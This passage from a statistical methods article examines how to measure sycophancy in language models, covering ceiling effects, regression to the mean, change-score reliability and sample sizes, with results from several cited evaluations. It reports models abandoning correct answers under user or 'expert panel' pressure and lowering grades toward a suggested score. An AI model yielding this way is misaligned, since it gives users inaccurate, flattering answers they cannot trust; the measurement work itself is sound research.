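This can create a large false difference between models with equal accuracy. Suppose one model always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right, while another has a 60% chance of getting each question right. After the first round, the tester keeps only the questions each model got right, which is about 60 for each. When the tester asks those questions again without pressure, the first model changes none of its answers and the second changes about 40% of them.

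If the pressured question comes in a new conversation, the right control is an independent second answer. If the user objects within the same conversation, an independent answer would overstate the natural flip rate, because models tend to stick to what they have already written. The three models that reversed about 1% or fewer of their answers on Huang and Zhang's hardest arithmetic problems would have given a different answer 27% to 41% of the time if they had answered again independently.

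A tester can also avoid the selection effect by using one set of sampled answers to choose questions and another to measure the baseline. De Marez and colleagues largely avoid it by reading the probabilities of the true and false answers directly and averaging over both orders of the options, so a question doesn't qualify because of one lucky answer. They also require at least one correct answer in 20 free-form attempts. This is a lenient requirement, but the median question they kept had 19 correct answers.

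### What happens on a common set of questions

Scoring every model on the same questions removes one of the problems. *Talked Out of the Truth*, which tests models that reason about images, reports results both ways. Its five models answered between 46% and 67% of 462 questions correctly at baseline, and the common set contains 126 that all five got right. The table gives the share of pressured replies in which AI judges saw the model's reasoning give way to the user, when the pressure came in a single prompt:

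| Model | Questions in its own set | Rate on its own set | Rate on the common set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 214 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 251 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 285 | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 300 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 308 | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the gaps between models differ. GPT and Claude are practically tied on their own sets and 10 points apart on the common one. When the user applied pressure in a second turn, they swapped places and the other three models kept theirs (a rank correlation of 0.90).

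The paper attributes the lower rates to the common set containing questions that all the models handle well, but that is probably only part of the reason. SB-Bench, a set of questions about stereotypes on which all the models were relatively robust, makes up half of the common set but only about 30% to 37% of each model's own set. Based on the average rate for each dataset, this difference alone would lower the overall rate by about 7 points, roughly half of the average drop.

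A common set is also limited by the weakest model. Mistral answered only one clock-reading question correctly, so the comparison excludes that category. Adding more models would shrink the set further and leave mostly easy questions, where near-boundary answers are least likely. De Marez and colleagues lose fewer questions by matching them separately for each pair of models.

Using common questions does not correct for regression to the mean, which could matter for the pathology questions. These have yes-or-no answers, so any change from a correct answer is a change to the answer the user suggested. The five models got between 53% and 66% of them right, and guessing would get 50%. The low scores could come from consistent mistakes or from unstable answers. A second run without pressure would show how many of the correct answers were luck, but the test did not include one.

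A few questions can noticeably change the result of a small test. Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question and measured the change in how often Qwen2.5-3B caved. The rate rose by 14.3 percentage points on the 42 questions the model got right, but by 19.0 points on the 36 of those that another model also got right. The rate must therefore have fallen by about 14 points on the other six questions.

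### More accurate and more sycophantic

It would be natural to expect models to yield least where they know most. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this by asking three models the same questions in six languages, with 100 questions per language from each of two datasets. They then challenged every answer in four ways, none of which named an alternative. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted the expectation:

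| Dataset | Language | Correct at baseline | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | English | 70% | 64% |
| TruthfulQA | Japanese | 60% | 10% |
| GlobalMMLU (academic subjects) | English | 73% | 63% |
| GlobalMMLU | Japanese | 52% | 25% |

Qwen was most accurate in English on both datasets, and it also yielded most in English. It was least accurate and yielded least in Japanese. With only 100 questions per language, the accuracy gap on TruthfulQA could be due to chance, but the difference in yielding is much too large for that.

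The gap between English and Japanese almost certainly can't be explained by Qwen getting different questions right in each language. On TruthfulQA, it abandoned about 45 of its 70 correct answers in English, averaged over the four challenges, and about 6 of its 60 in Japanese. If it got 50 questions right in both languages, it got 20 right only in English. Even if it abandoned all 20 of those, it must also have abandoned about 25 of the shared 50 in English, compared with at most about 6 in Japanese. The different question sets could account for the whole gap only if the overlap were about 30 questions, the smallest number arithmetically possible.

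Pokharel and Agrawal say that GPT 5.4 mini shows the opposite trend, because it was the most accurate of the three models and yielded least, but that is a comparison between models. Across languages on TruthfulQA, GPT looks a little like Qwen, since Russian was both its least accurate language (73%) and the one in which it abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers (16%). High accuracy can evidently go with either high or low rates of yielding, so a tester can't use one to predict the other.

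Their results also show that, in every combination of model and dataset, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers (64% to 85%) than of their right ones (21% to 64%). Between 40% and 45% of the changed wrong answers became correct. A test that counts only abandoned correct answers misses these corrections, so it can give the same score to a model that corrects its mistakes when challenged and one that keeps them.

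## Does the ceiling explain a small shift?

When a model with a high baseline barely moves under pressure, testers usually check for a ceiling by correlating change scores with baselines across a group of models. A ceiling should make this correlation negative by limiting how much the high-baseline models can rise, but the correlation is usually negative even when no model is near a ceiling.

### Why change and baseline are correlated anyway

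Any error in the baseline also affects the change score, in the opposite direction. If a lucky run raises a model's baseline by 3 points, its change score falls by 3 points. Over many models, such errors produce a negative correlation between baseline and change score.

Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, give the general formula. They study recovery from strokes, where researchers have argued for years about why the worst-affected patients seem to improve most. For baseline scores x and later scores y, with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y and a correlation of r between them,

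correlation of x with (y − x) = (rσ_y − σ_x) / √(σ_x² + σ_y² − 2rσ_xσ_y)

If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, this simplifies to −√((1 − r)/2). The expected correlation is −0.45 at r = 0.6 and still −0.22 at r = 0.9. With 20 models, a correlation of −0.45 is just large enough to be statistically significant in a test against zero, so a tester could wrongly infer a ceiling effect on a scale that has no ceiling.

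Switching to percentage change doesn't help. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that the usual test of percentage change against baseline is also misleading.

Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, object that much of this worry is about notation. If the change is called z, the correlation of x with z no longer seems to have a shared term, but the correlation of x with y now does, because y = x + z. They argue that only shared measurement error distorts the result. In their simulations, true change was unrelated to the true baseline, yet errors with half the range of the true scores produced a correlation of about −0.2 between the measured values, and errors with the full range about −0.5.

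A negative correlation between error-free scores would be a fact about the models, but it wouldn't be evidence of a ceiling, because models that agree readily without pressure might be less responsive to pressure. A negative correlation therefore has at least three possible causes: noise, a ceiling and a real difference in disposition.

### Oldham's and Blomqvist's methods

In 1962, P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change, y − x, with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline, x. The covariance of y − x with y + x is σ_y² − σ_x², so Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have equal variance. Equal noise in both runs adds the same amount to each variance, so it cannot create a difference between them. Goldsmith and colleagues prefer the ratio of the variances, σ_y²/σ_x², which contains the same information.

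Oldham's method can miss a ceiling when AI models respond differently to pressure. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, point out that if individuals respond differently to a treatment, their scores spread out afterward, even when response is unrelated to baseline. Suppose models' baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points, and pressure adds an amount that also has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to baseline. The scores under pressure then have a standard deviation of 14.1, and Oldham's correlation is +0.45 instead of zero. If a ceiling reduced that standard deviation to 10, Oldham's correlation would be exactly zero and the tester would miss the ceiling. The tester can't assume that all models respond equally, because differences in response are what the tester is trying to measure.

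Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) add in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that Oldham's method tests something slightly different, because it relates change to the midpoint between the two scores.

Nils Blomqvist's method, from 1977, corrects for noise directly but requires an estimate of how much there is. Let s be the slope when change is regressed on baseline, and R the reliability of the baseline, meaning the share of its variation that is not noise. Then

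corrected slope = (s + 1 − R) / R

With a slope of −0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, the corrected slope is −0.125, so most of the apparent dependence on baseline was noise. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, show that this is the ordinary correction for a noisy predictor, which divides the slope of pressured scores on baseline scores (the slope ANCOVA uses) by the reliability, R. Here that gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and subtracting 1 gives −0.125 again.

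When Chiolero and colleagues simulated the growth of 500 children, Blomqvist's method gave the right answer on average as long as they knew the amount of noise. But its estimates vary a lot in small and moderate samples, so Fontanari and Santos (2025) recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with R − 1, the slope that noise alone would produce. In the example, R − 1 is −0.2, so the tester would check whether −0.3 is convincingly steeper.

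AI testers can estimate reliability by running the baseline again, which is much harder to do with stroke patients. If models' true baselines vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and run-to-run noise adds 3, then R is 0.96 and noise alone gives a slope of only −0.04. Noise is a much bigger problem when the tester correlates change with baseline across single questions, each answered once or twice.

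Neither method works well for scores near a ceiling, because both assume that noise is the same size everywhere, but agreement rates vary less near 100%.

### What a ceiling does to the spread of scores

In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) simulated patients on a 66-point scale of arm movement, with baselines spread evenly from 0 to 65. Every patient had the same underlying recovery of 33 points, but the researchers set any score above 66 to 66. This cap alone produced a correlation of −0.90 between change and baseline.

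Hope and colleagues then shuffled the final scores among the patients, which removed any link between a patient's baseline and final scores. The correlation between baseline and change was still −0.88. Because of the ceiling, the final scores varied so little that differences in "change" were mostly differences in baseline with the sign reversed.

Oldham's method does not solve this problem. In the unshuffled simulation, it gives a correlation of about −0.8. This correctly rules out noise, since the simulation had none, but a tester who didn't know about the ceiling might conclude that patients who started high had less capacity to recover. Hope and colleagues warn that ceilings confound all such tests. They suggest reporting how lopsided the scores are and, as a rough remedy, dropping the patients who end at the maximum, which removed the false correlation in their simulation.

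A more informative approach is to check whether a ceiling fits the data better than the alternatives do. Goldsmith and colleagues did this with three sets of stroke data. Their candidates included a constant gain up to a maximum score and proportional recovery, in which patients regain a fixed share of what they have lost. (Dividing an AI model's shift by its headroom assumes the same kind of proportionality.) They fitted each candidate to some of the patients and measured how well it predicted the rest. The constant gain with a ceiling did worse than its competitors in all three datasets, although the procedure had correctly identified it in simulated data generated that way.

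The result applies only to patients whom the original studies had classed as recovering, and selecting patients this way can greatly change the correlation between change and baseline. In one of the datasets, with 30 patients, removing seven who had recovered poorly moved the correlation from −0.49 to −0.95.

Testers could run the same comparison on AI models. If pressure adds the same number of points to every model's rate until it hits the ceiling, models with enough room should all rise equally, and the others should end at exactly 100%. If pressure instead turns a fixed share of disagreements into agreements, shifts should shrink steadily as baselines rise, and no model should reach 100%. Distinguishing the two patterns takes more models than most published tests include.

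Chong and colleagues dispute that a ceiling makes the results wrong. A patient who reaches the maximum score of 66 has recovered everything the scale measures, and patients rarely end up better than they were before the stroke. Similarly, a model that goes from 90% to 100% agreement has yielded on every question. The 100% score is an accurate record of what the model did on the test, but it sets only a lower limit on how strongly the model tends to yield.

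### AI graders pulled down from the top

Most published checks on AI models use a simpler method, which is to repeat the analysis on cases away from the ceiling. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below 4, and it lowered most models' grades.

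A ceiling works differently here because the shifts run downward from the top of the scale. A text graded 5 can fall the full length of the scale, so the ceiling cannot make its drop small. However, the ceiling could create a false drop, because if a model always gives a text 5, anything that disturbs the grading, even random noise, can only lower the average.

The researchers regressed the shifts on distance from the ceiling across all 160 combinations of model and text. Drops were smaller by 0.21 for each point of distance (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41), as expected under this explanation. After they allowed for differences between models and types of task, the figure was 0.30 (−0.05 to 0.65). The baseline appears on both sides of this regression too, but each baseline averages about 400 gradings, so noise probably contributes little to the slope. A bigger problem is that the adjusted interval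 is compatible with both no ceiling effect and a large one.

The second check is more convincing. In 60 of the combinations, the baseline grade was between 3.0 and 4.5, leaving room to move either way. Grades fell in 50 of the 60, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227. The average drop for the full set is 0.247, calculated from the published effects for the eight models, so the drop is nearly as large away from the ceiling. The ceiling therefore cannot be the main reason for the average drop. But the 60 combinations pool different models, so this check doesn't show whether a ceiling affects how the models rank.

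The ranking depends heavily on the measure. The table shows four of the eight models. A text counts as accepted if its grade is at least 4.

| Model | Drop in grade | Drop in standard deviations | Fall in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.44 | 22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.71 | 3.1 points |

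Claude has the largest raw drop of the eight models but only the fourth-largest standardized drop. Llama-3.2-3B has the largest standardized drop because its grades vary so little. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.36 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.6 for Claude. Grades can vary this little when they bunch at a ceiling, so standardizing can exaggerate the shift of a model that grades near the top.

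### Which ceiling did the check remove?

Hu and Qu compared the effect of a wrong answer from a panel of experts with that of the same answer from no stated speaker. They also repeated the analysis away from a ceiling, keeping only questions on which the model had initially given its answer a probability below 90%. With no stated speaker, models abandoned 77.3% of their correct answers to these questions, compared with 66.5% overall. Attributing the wrong answer to the expert panel raised this rate by 11.0 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 17.2), compared with 12.9 overall.

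Leaving out the most confident answers therefore made little difference to the panel's effect. Even with no speaker to defer to, models changed 52% to 70% of the answers they had given more than 99% probability, so high confidence did little to prevent a change. Hu and Qu read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so chance variation between runs cannot explain these results.

But the panel's effect has another ceiling, which this check does not address. If a model already abandons most of its answers with no speaker, a panel can add little. The less confident questions actually have less room for the panel's effect, 22.7 points compared with 33.5. The rates for individual models are more useful here:

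| Model | Flipped, no speaker | Flipped, expert panel | Added by panel | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 63.0% | 21.0 points | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 63.8% | 2.7 points | 7% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 62.1% | 63.7% | 1.6 points | 4% |
| Llama-8B | 68.6% | 98.3% | 29.7 points | 95% |
| Qwen-3B | 73.3% | 88.3% | 15.0 points | 56% |
| Qwen-7B | 91.8% | 95.4% | 3.6 points | 44% |

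The panel had a small effect on three of these models. A ceiling is a plausible explanation for Qwen-7B, because at most 8.2 more points were available. It is not plausible for Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, which both started at around 60%, far from the range where a percentage scale compresses differences. Each had nearly 40 points of room and rose by less than a tenth of that. Llama-8B started higher than either and rose by almost 30 points.

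The usual correlation would not have shown any of this. Across the six models, the correlation between the panel's added effect and the rate with no speaker is −0.30. With so few models, that could easily be chance, and coupling would make a negative value likely anyway.

### A ceiling claim that the data do not support

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) attributes one model's small shift to a ceiling. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated, were truthful or deceptive. A user then contradicted each answer. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer in 13.0% of all cases, compared with 18.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Jittham argues that GPT-4.1 had little room to drift further because it already called 92.5% of reviews truthful.

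That ceiling doesn't explain the difference, because the user always argued for the opposite of the model's answer. GPT-4.1 first called 185 reviews truthful, and for those the user pushed it toward "deceptive", away from its ceiling. It could have changed its answer on every one of them.

The ceiling does limit another measure in the same study, the rise in the share of reviews called truthful. GPT-4.1's share rose by 4 points, while the other models' shares rose by 11 to 15. GPT-4.1 had only 15 reviews left to move into the truthful group, so the ceiling could explain its smaller rise.

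Jittham also tested the ceiling explanation by correlating the models' initial rates of "truthful" answers with how often they abandoned correct ones. The result was r = −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation is +0.54. In an appendix, Jittham rightly calls the result inconclusive and recommends testing at least 15 to 20 models.

A more serious problem is that the published figures are inconsistent. There are only two possible answers, so a model that changes its mind either loses a correct answer or gains one. GPT-4.1 changed 15.5% of its answers, and 13.0% of all its answers went from right to wrong. The remaining 2.5% must have gone from wrong to right, so its accuracy should have fallen by 10.5 points. The reported fall is 3.5 points, from 56.0% to 52.5%. None of the six models' figures match:

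| Model | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Implied loss of accuracy | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.5% | 18.0% | 11.5 points | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.5% | 13.0% | 10.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 14.5% | 8.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5% | 24.0% | 16.5 points | 8.5 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.0% | 19.5% | 13.0 points | 6.0 points |
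| DeepSeek V3 | 34.0% | 27.5% | 21.0 points | 7.0 points |

GPT-4.1's 13.0% figure looks impossible given its separate results for genuine and fabricated reviews. It judged 98 of the 100 genuine reviews correctly at baseline and 99 under pressure. It had only two wrong answers to correct, and its total rose by one, so it abandoned at most one correct answer there. It judged only 14 fabricated reviews correctly at baseline, so it abandoned at most 14 more. That makes at most 15 correct answers abandoned out of 200, or 7.5%.

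The model's first answers in the pressured conversations might have differed from its baseline answers, which would loosen this limit. But Jittham used the same prompt both times and chose settings meant to make answers repeatable, so any differences should be small. Jittham also reports that pressure raised the share of "truthful" answers by a mean of 12.8 points, but the figures for the six models average 11.2.

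Until someone reconciles these numbers, we can't conclude from the study whether a ceiling kept GPT-4.1's shift small. The study's general warning about ceilings is sound and doesn't depend on these data.

### Results that would settle the question

The quickest check is to compare the shift with the largest shift possible. If a model shifted 2.7 points out of a possible 39, as Mistral-7B did, no hard limit stopped it from shifting further. The limit might have stopped a model that shifted most of the possible distance, but an overall rate cannot show whether it did.

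The next step is to look at individual questions. Suppose model B, which went from 90% to 96%, always agreed with the user on 80 out of 100 questions without pressure and agreed half the time on the other 20. Pressure could not raise agreement on the 80, so to raise the overall rate by 6 points, it must have raised agreement on the other 20 from 50% to 80%.

The tester can then compare B with model A on questions where A also agreed about half the time. If A rises by 15 points on those questions and B by 30, B shifts at least as readily as A when it has room to rise, and the ceiling explains why its overall shift was smaller. If A instead rises by 40 points, B is harder to move, and the ceiling doesn't fully explain its smaller overall shift. The tester needs one baseline run to choose the questions and another to measure the shift.

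With 20 or more models, the tester can also check whether shifts shrink faster than noise would predict as the baseline rises, and whether the pattern fits a ceiling. With a hard ceiling, shifts should be roughly constant among models with plenty of room and smaller only among those that end near 100%. If shifts already shrink between baselines of 20% and 50%, something other than a hard ceiling is affecting them.

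None of these checks can help if B agreed with the user every time on 90 questions and never on the other 10, because B would have no questions in the middle of the scale to compare with A's. The tester would need new questions on which B's answers vary more, or could push B in the opposite direction, where its agreement rate can fall by up to 90 points.

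## Is the difference between models larger than the noise?

Chance might explain why model B shifted less than model A, even if a ceiling doesn't. The comparison uses four scores, a baseline and a pressured score for each model, and noise in any of them affects the result. Psychologists argued for decades about whether to trust such differences, and parts of that argument apply to AI models.

### How reliable is a change score?

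Suppose a tester scores many models at baseline and under pressure. Write σ_x and σ_y for the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, r for their correlation, and R_x and R_y for their reliabilities (the share of variation that isn't noise). If the errors in the two scores are independent,

reliability of change = (σ_x²R_x + σ_y²R_y − 2rσ_xσ_y) / (σ_x² + σ_y² − 2rσ_xσ_y)

The numerator is the variance of the true changes, and the denominator is the variance of the observed ones. If the two sets of scores have the same spread, the same reliability R, and a correlation of r, the formula simplifies to (R − r)/(1 − r). For example, if each score has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the change is only 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Subtraction removes most of the real variation, because the two scores share it, but keeps the errors from both.

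Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued that gain scores are rarely useful. Selecting people for large raw gains, for example, tends to favor those who started low. They also saw no reason to subtract the whole first score rather than whatever fraction of it the data might support. They concluded that people who ask about gain scores would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways."

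Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example. Willett's summary, in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, describes the paper as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), point out that the textbook argument against gain scores assumes equal spreads before and after, which is the least favorable case when the two tests are equally reliable. If pressure doubled the spread of the models' scores in the example, the reliability of change would be 0.72 instead of 0.5.

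Errors that affect both scores equally also cancel in the subtraction, so tests with a matched control benefit. AI testers can collect more answers than psychologists usually could, and four times as many answers per model would raise the reliability in the example from 0.5 to 0.8. Williams and Zimmerman accept that many gain scores are unreliable in practice, but deny that subtraction inherently makes them so.

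A high reliability can still be misleading. Williams and Zimmerman list a ceiling as one cause of unequal spreads. If pressure took every model to 100%, each shift would be 100 minus the baseline. The shifts would be exactly as reliable as the baselines, at 0.9, but would contain no information about which model yields most readily.

### Ranking models and detecting movement

Suppose pressure adds exactly 10 points to the agreement rate of each of 20 models. Their true shifts are identical, so the change scores have zero reliability and any ranking of the models by shift is noise. But if noise gives the observed shifts a standard deviation of 3 points, the average shift has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of only 0.7 points, so the overall shift is still easy to detect.

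*Unreliability of difference scores* (Overall and Woodward, 1975) made this argument about experiments that compare treatment groups. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (Humphreys and Drasgow, 1989) objected that the argument's statistical model rarely suits psychological data. In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* (1989), Overall replied that he had never dismissed the reliability of the original scores. Noise in those scores weakens the correlation between them, and subtraction improves precision only when they correlate strongly. Even Cronbach and Furby accepted the difference between two averages as the best available estimate of a group's average change.

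Low reliability is a problem for ranking 20 models, which depends on real differences between their shifts, but not for testing whether pressure shifted the models' behavior. To compare two particular models, a tester can treat the questions as the individuals and the models as the groups. The models' average shifts over 1,000 questions may differ clearly even when the shifts on single questions are very unreliable.

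Rankings can also be useful despite some noise. *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (Lord, 1958) showed that a difference with very low reliability can still be useful for judging individuals. If true shifts and errors both follow normal distributions, measured shifts with a reliability of 0.5 put two randomly chosen models in the right order 75% of the time, and those with a reliability of 0.8 do so 85% of the time.

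### Errors near a ceiling

For an agreement rate p based on n independent answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) on the percentage scale and approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)) in log-odds. The product p(1 − p) shrinks near a ceiling, so the error gets smaller on the first scale and larger on the second. If each of the four scores for models A and B comes from 200 independent answers, the shifts and their standard errors are:

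| Scale | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 (error 4.9) | 6 (error 2.5) | A ahead by 9 (error 5.5) |
| Log-odds | 0.62 (error 0.20) | 0.98 (error 0.43) | B ahead by 0.36 (error 0.48) |

Each model shifted by more than two standard errors on both scales, so pressure probably affected both models. But the difference between the models is less than two standard errors on both scales, so a tester with this much data could not tell which model shifted more.

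B's large error in log-odds comes mostly from its pressured score, where it disagreed only 8 times in 200. If it had disagreed 6 times, its shift would have been only one percentage point larger, but its shift in log-odds would have risen from 0.98 to 1.28.

The ordinary standard error formula fails at the ceiling. If B had agreed 200 times out of 200, its standard error on the percentage scale would be zero, as if it could never disagree. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, where intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are often wrong. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100% for 200 agreements out of 200, and from 83.9% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

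A ceiling can also change which questions seem to have shifted. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports tests of open models on 240 moral stories at 741 points in their training. The researchers wrote each model's first verdict themselves, then measured how much more likely the model was to abandon it under pressure. They ran every story with the two possible answers in both orders and checked whether the same stories shifted most in each order.

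For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, this reliability was −0.01 on the probability scale and 0.71 in log-odds. Even without pressure, the order of the options strongly affects which verdicts this model abandons. Pressure can add little where the model would have switched anyway. The model's behavior without pressure accounts for 90% of the variation in the raw shifts but only 21% of the variation in the log-odds shifts. Log-odds aren't always more reliable, though. For OLMo-3 7B Think on factual claims, the median reliability for a single line from the user was 0.64 on the probability scale and −0.20 in log-odds.

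### Which items really changed?

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. Their reliable change index divides the change by its standard error and counts anything beyond 1.96 in either direction as reliable. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered every question ten times. The study measured changes in accuracy after an update, but a tester could use the same method to study sycophancy by comparing answers with and without pressure.

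Cacioli excluded 52.4% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67.4% for the Qwen pair, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the 652 questions left for Qwen, accuracy reliably rose on 306 and reliably fell on 254. These changes mostly canceled out, leaving an overall gain of 2.8 points.

Accuracy on individual questions also tended to move toward the middle. Among questions Llama 3 rarely answered correctly, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it nearly always answered correctly, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this pattern comes from the threshold for counting a change. For the Llama pair, a change had to exceed 0.167, which means at least two answers in ten, so a question that started with one correct answer in ten could not count as worse. Cacioli attributes the pattern to regression toward the middle, but adds that Llama got worse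 in physics and Qwen in law, which regression alone would not explain.

The threshold is also too lenient for questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. It uses one standard error for all 2,000 questions, and the many that a model always answers the same way lower that error. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would still differ by at least two answers in ten about half the time. Cacioli lists the single standard error as a limitation but considers it conservative overall, because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty classified even more changes as reliable.

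The published counts for Llama conflict. Among the 952 questions left after exclusions, 321 reliably improved and 270 got worse, but the percentages for all 2,000 questions imply only 220 and 206. The conflict matters because only the first pair exceeds 229, the upper limit of what Cacioli found by chance when shuffling the version labels. The evidence that individual questions changed is stronger for Qwen, where the median reliable change was nine answers in ten, far more than sampling noise would produce. But the number of Qwen questions that got worse was within the range that shuffling produced, so the data don't show a systematic decline on those questions.

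### Sampling noise and question noise

A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have given a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of noise. With n questions answered K times each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + sampling variance / K) / n

Repeating each question reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

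*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that a tester who cares only about these particular questions can ignore the first term. Someone who wants to know how a model handles moral questions in general needs both terms. Huang and Zhang's intervals account for the choice of stories because they come from repeatedly resampling the stories.

Miller advises against removing sampling noise by lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), because this changes the model's behavior and can turn sampling noise into variation between questions. At a temperature of zero, a model that agreed 60% of the time on some question would agree every time, which puts that question at its ceiling.

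Putting the same questions to both models is a better way to reduce noise. For each question, the tester calculates

d = (A's pressured score − A's baseline) − (B's pressured score − B's baseline)

and divides the standard deviation of d by √n to get the standard error of the average. Suppose A and B both answered the same 200 questions, and each model's baseline and pressured answers correlate at 0.5. Even if the two models' answers are unrelated to each other, the standard error falls from 5.5 points to 3.9. A's lead of 9 points then has a 95% interval from 1.3 to 16.7, so it is probably real. In log-odds, the error falls only to 0.35, and B's lead of 0.36 could still easily be chance.

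Wang reports larger gains when pairing is combined with repeated answers. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models that get about half the questions right must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to 2 to 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, where similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Pairing across models may help less with sycophancy, since the questions a model answers inconsistently tend to differ from one model to another.

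Related questions need a further correction. If a tester tries 13 wordings of an objection on one story, the results are not 13 independent observations. Miller found that accounting for such clusters could triple the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives an extreme case from programming. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each condition, for 468 runs per condition. Runs on the same task were so similar that the 468 runs carried only as much information as roughly 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper concludes that only more tasks would have helped.

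### Comparing many models

A leaderboard of eleven models contains 55 pairs. If all eleven shifted equally, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce between two and three false differences on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

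The correction also changed the results for real models. Six models answered the same 1,497 questions, and the best and worst differed in accuracy by 5.3 points. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterward. One of those three narrowly missed significance under a different but equally defensible analysis, so even a corrected ranking can depend on which analysis is used.

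The correction has to cover every pair the tester could have reported. A tester who looks at the leaderboard and then tests only the largest gap has in effect compared all 55 pairs. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore tests every pair and corrects for all of them, either with Holm's method, a less conservative version of Bonferroni, or by controlling the expected share of false findings.

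Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, using a regression with a term for each question. If the questions come in clusters, the regression should also include a term for each cluster. Leaving out the question terms would lose the advantage of giving every model the same questions. This kind of regression can also handle incomplete data, such as the wording check in *Talked Out of the Truth*, where only 23 of the 136 questions went to all five models. For a pressure test, the tester can use each model's shift on each question as its score.

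### How many questions would settle it?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

questions, where V is the variance of d across questions, which a small pilot test can estimate. If the percentages for A and B are their true rates, the requirements are:

| True difference | Independent answers in each of the four conditions | Same questions throughout |
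|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 9 points | 590 | 300 |
| B ahead by 0.36 in log-odds | 2,730 | 1,460 |

(The last column again assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each model's baseline and pressured answers. The log-odds row uses the corresponding variance on that scale.)

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. If all pairs of eleven models were compared, rather than only A and B, the Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement from 300 questions to about 660. Asking each question repeatedly can reduce the number of questions needed, but not the total number of answers. If sampling noise accounts for half of V, asking each question ten times lowers the requirement from 300 questions to about 165, but each model then has to give 1,650 answers per condition instead of 300.

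Showing that two models shift by nearly the same amount takes more data than finding a 9-point gap. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because the interval around the estimated difference may be wide. For models like A and B, narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,300 questions.

With about 1,500 shared questions, a tester would probably confirm both that A shifted more in percentage points and that B shifted more in log-odds. More answers would make each result more certain but wouldn't help the tester decide which scale to use.

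## Does the difference hold when the test changes?

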